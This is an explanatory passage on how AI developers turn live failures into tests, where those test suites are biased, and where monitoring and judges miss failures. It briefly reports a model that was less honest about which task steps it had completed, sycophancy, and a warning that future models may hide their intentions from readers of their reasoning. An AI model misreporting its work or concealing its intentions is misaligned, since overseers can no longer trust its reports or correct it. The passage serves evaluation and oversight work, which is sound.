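Tests can also stop a release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them perfectly. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps of a task it had carried out.

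### Turning failures into tests

A developer can turn a failure in live use into a test for future models. The developer removes personal details from the conversation, keeps the part that triggered the failure and writes instructions for a judge. Every new version then has to pass the test. The conversation can also become a seed for a fuzzer or auditing agent.

Finding a failure in live use helps developers catch it earlier the next time. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process after the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it understood the goblin habit, but its employees recognised it as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. They then added an instruction to suppress it.

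A test suite built this way reflects the weaknesses of older models. Let d(x) be the chance that someone notices and reports a failure on input x. The suite's inputs then have roughly these proportions:

```
Q(x)  ∝  P(x) · h_old(x) · d(x)
```

If the old model never failed on an input, or nobody noticed when it did, Q(x) is zero and the suite can't show that the new model fails on it. Variants of known failures cover some similar inputs, but they seldom cover an entirely different kind of problem.

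A test suite built from an old model's failures can also make a new model look better when it isn't. Suppose that each model fails in 1 percent of conversations, that the two models' failures are unrelated, and that each model always gives the same result on the same conversation. The old model then fails every test in the suite and the new one fails 1 percent, although users would see the same overall failure rate with both.

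This may partly explain why OpenAI's hard prompts, a suite of this kind, predicted the direction of large changes less accurately than ordinary conversations did. A suite can also go out of date when the product changes. OpenAI published results on its Production Benchmarks in the GPT-5.2-Codex system card, but wrote that it did not believe these conversational tests reflected the real risks of a coding model.

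Old failures still belong in the test suite, because a later update can bring them back. To find new failures as well, a developer can add a random sample of recent traffic for each release.

### The limits of monitoring

Privacy rules can keep developers from seeing the failures they want to study. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic limited its engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users' privacy but made the failed interactions harder to find.

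Monitoring data also often excludes part of the traffic, as OpenAI's study of deployment simulation excluded temporary chats. If a monitor covers 60 percent of traffic and finds a failure rate of 0.01 percent, but the rate in the other 40 percent is 0.1 percent, the overall rate is 0.046 percent, more than four times the monitored rate. The excluded conversations may well differ from the monitored ones, since people may choose temporary chats for the subjects they consider most sensitive.

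A judge can also overlook failures in the conversations it does read. In the same study, the judges labelled only the last reply, so they could miss harm that builds gradually across replies that are each acceptable. Williams and colleagues also warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions, which could make deception harder to recognise from their written reasoning.

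One way to look for failures that no judge recognises is to measure change instead. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run the same prompt many times and group the answers by meaning. They then compare the shares of each answer under two conditions, p and q:

```
distance  =  ½ Σ | p_i − q_i |
```

Suppose a bank's model approves a certain loan application in 90 percent of runs before an update and 70 percent afterwards. The distance between the old and new answers is 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different answers). The developer can measure this without deciding in advance which answer is wrong, but someone still has to judge whether the change is an improvement. If both versions share a fault, the distance can be zero.
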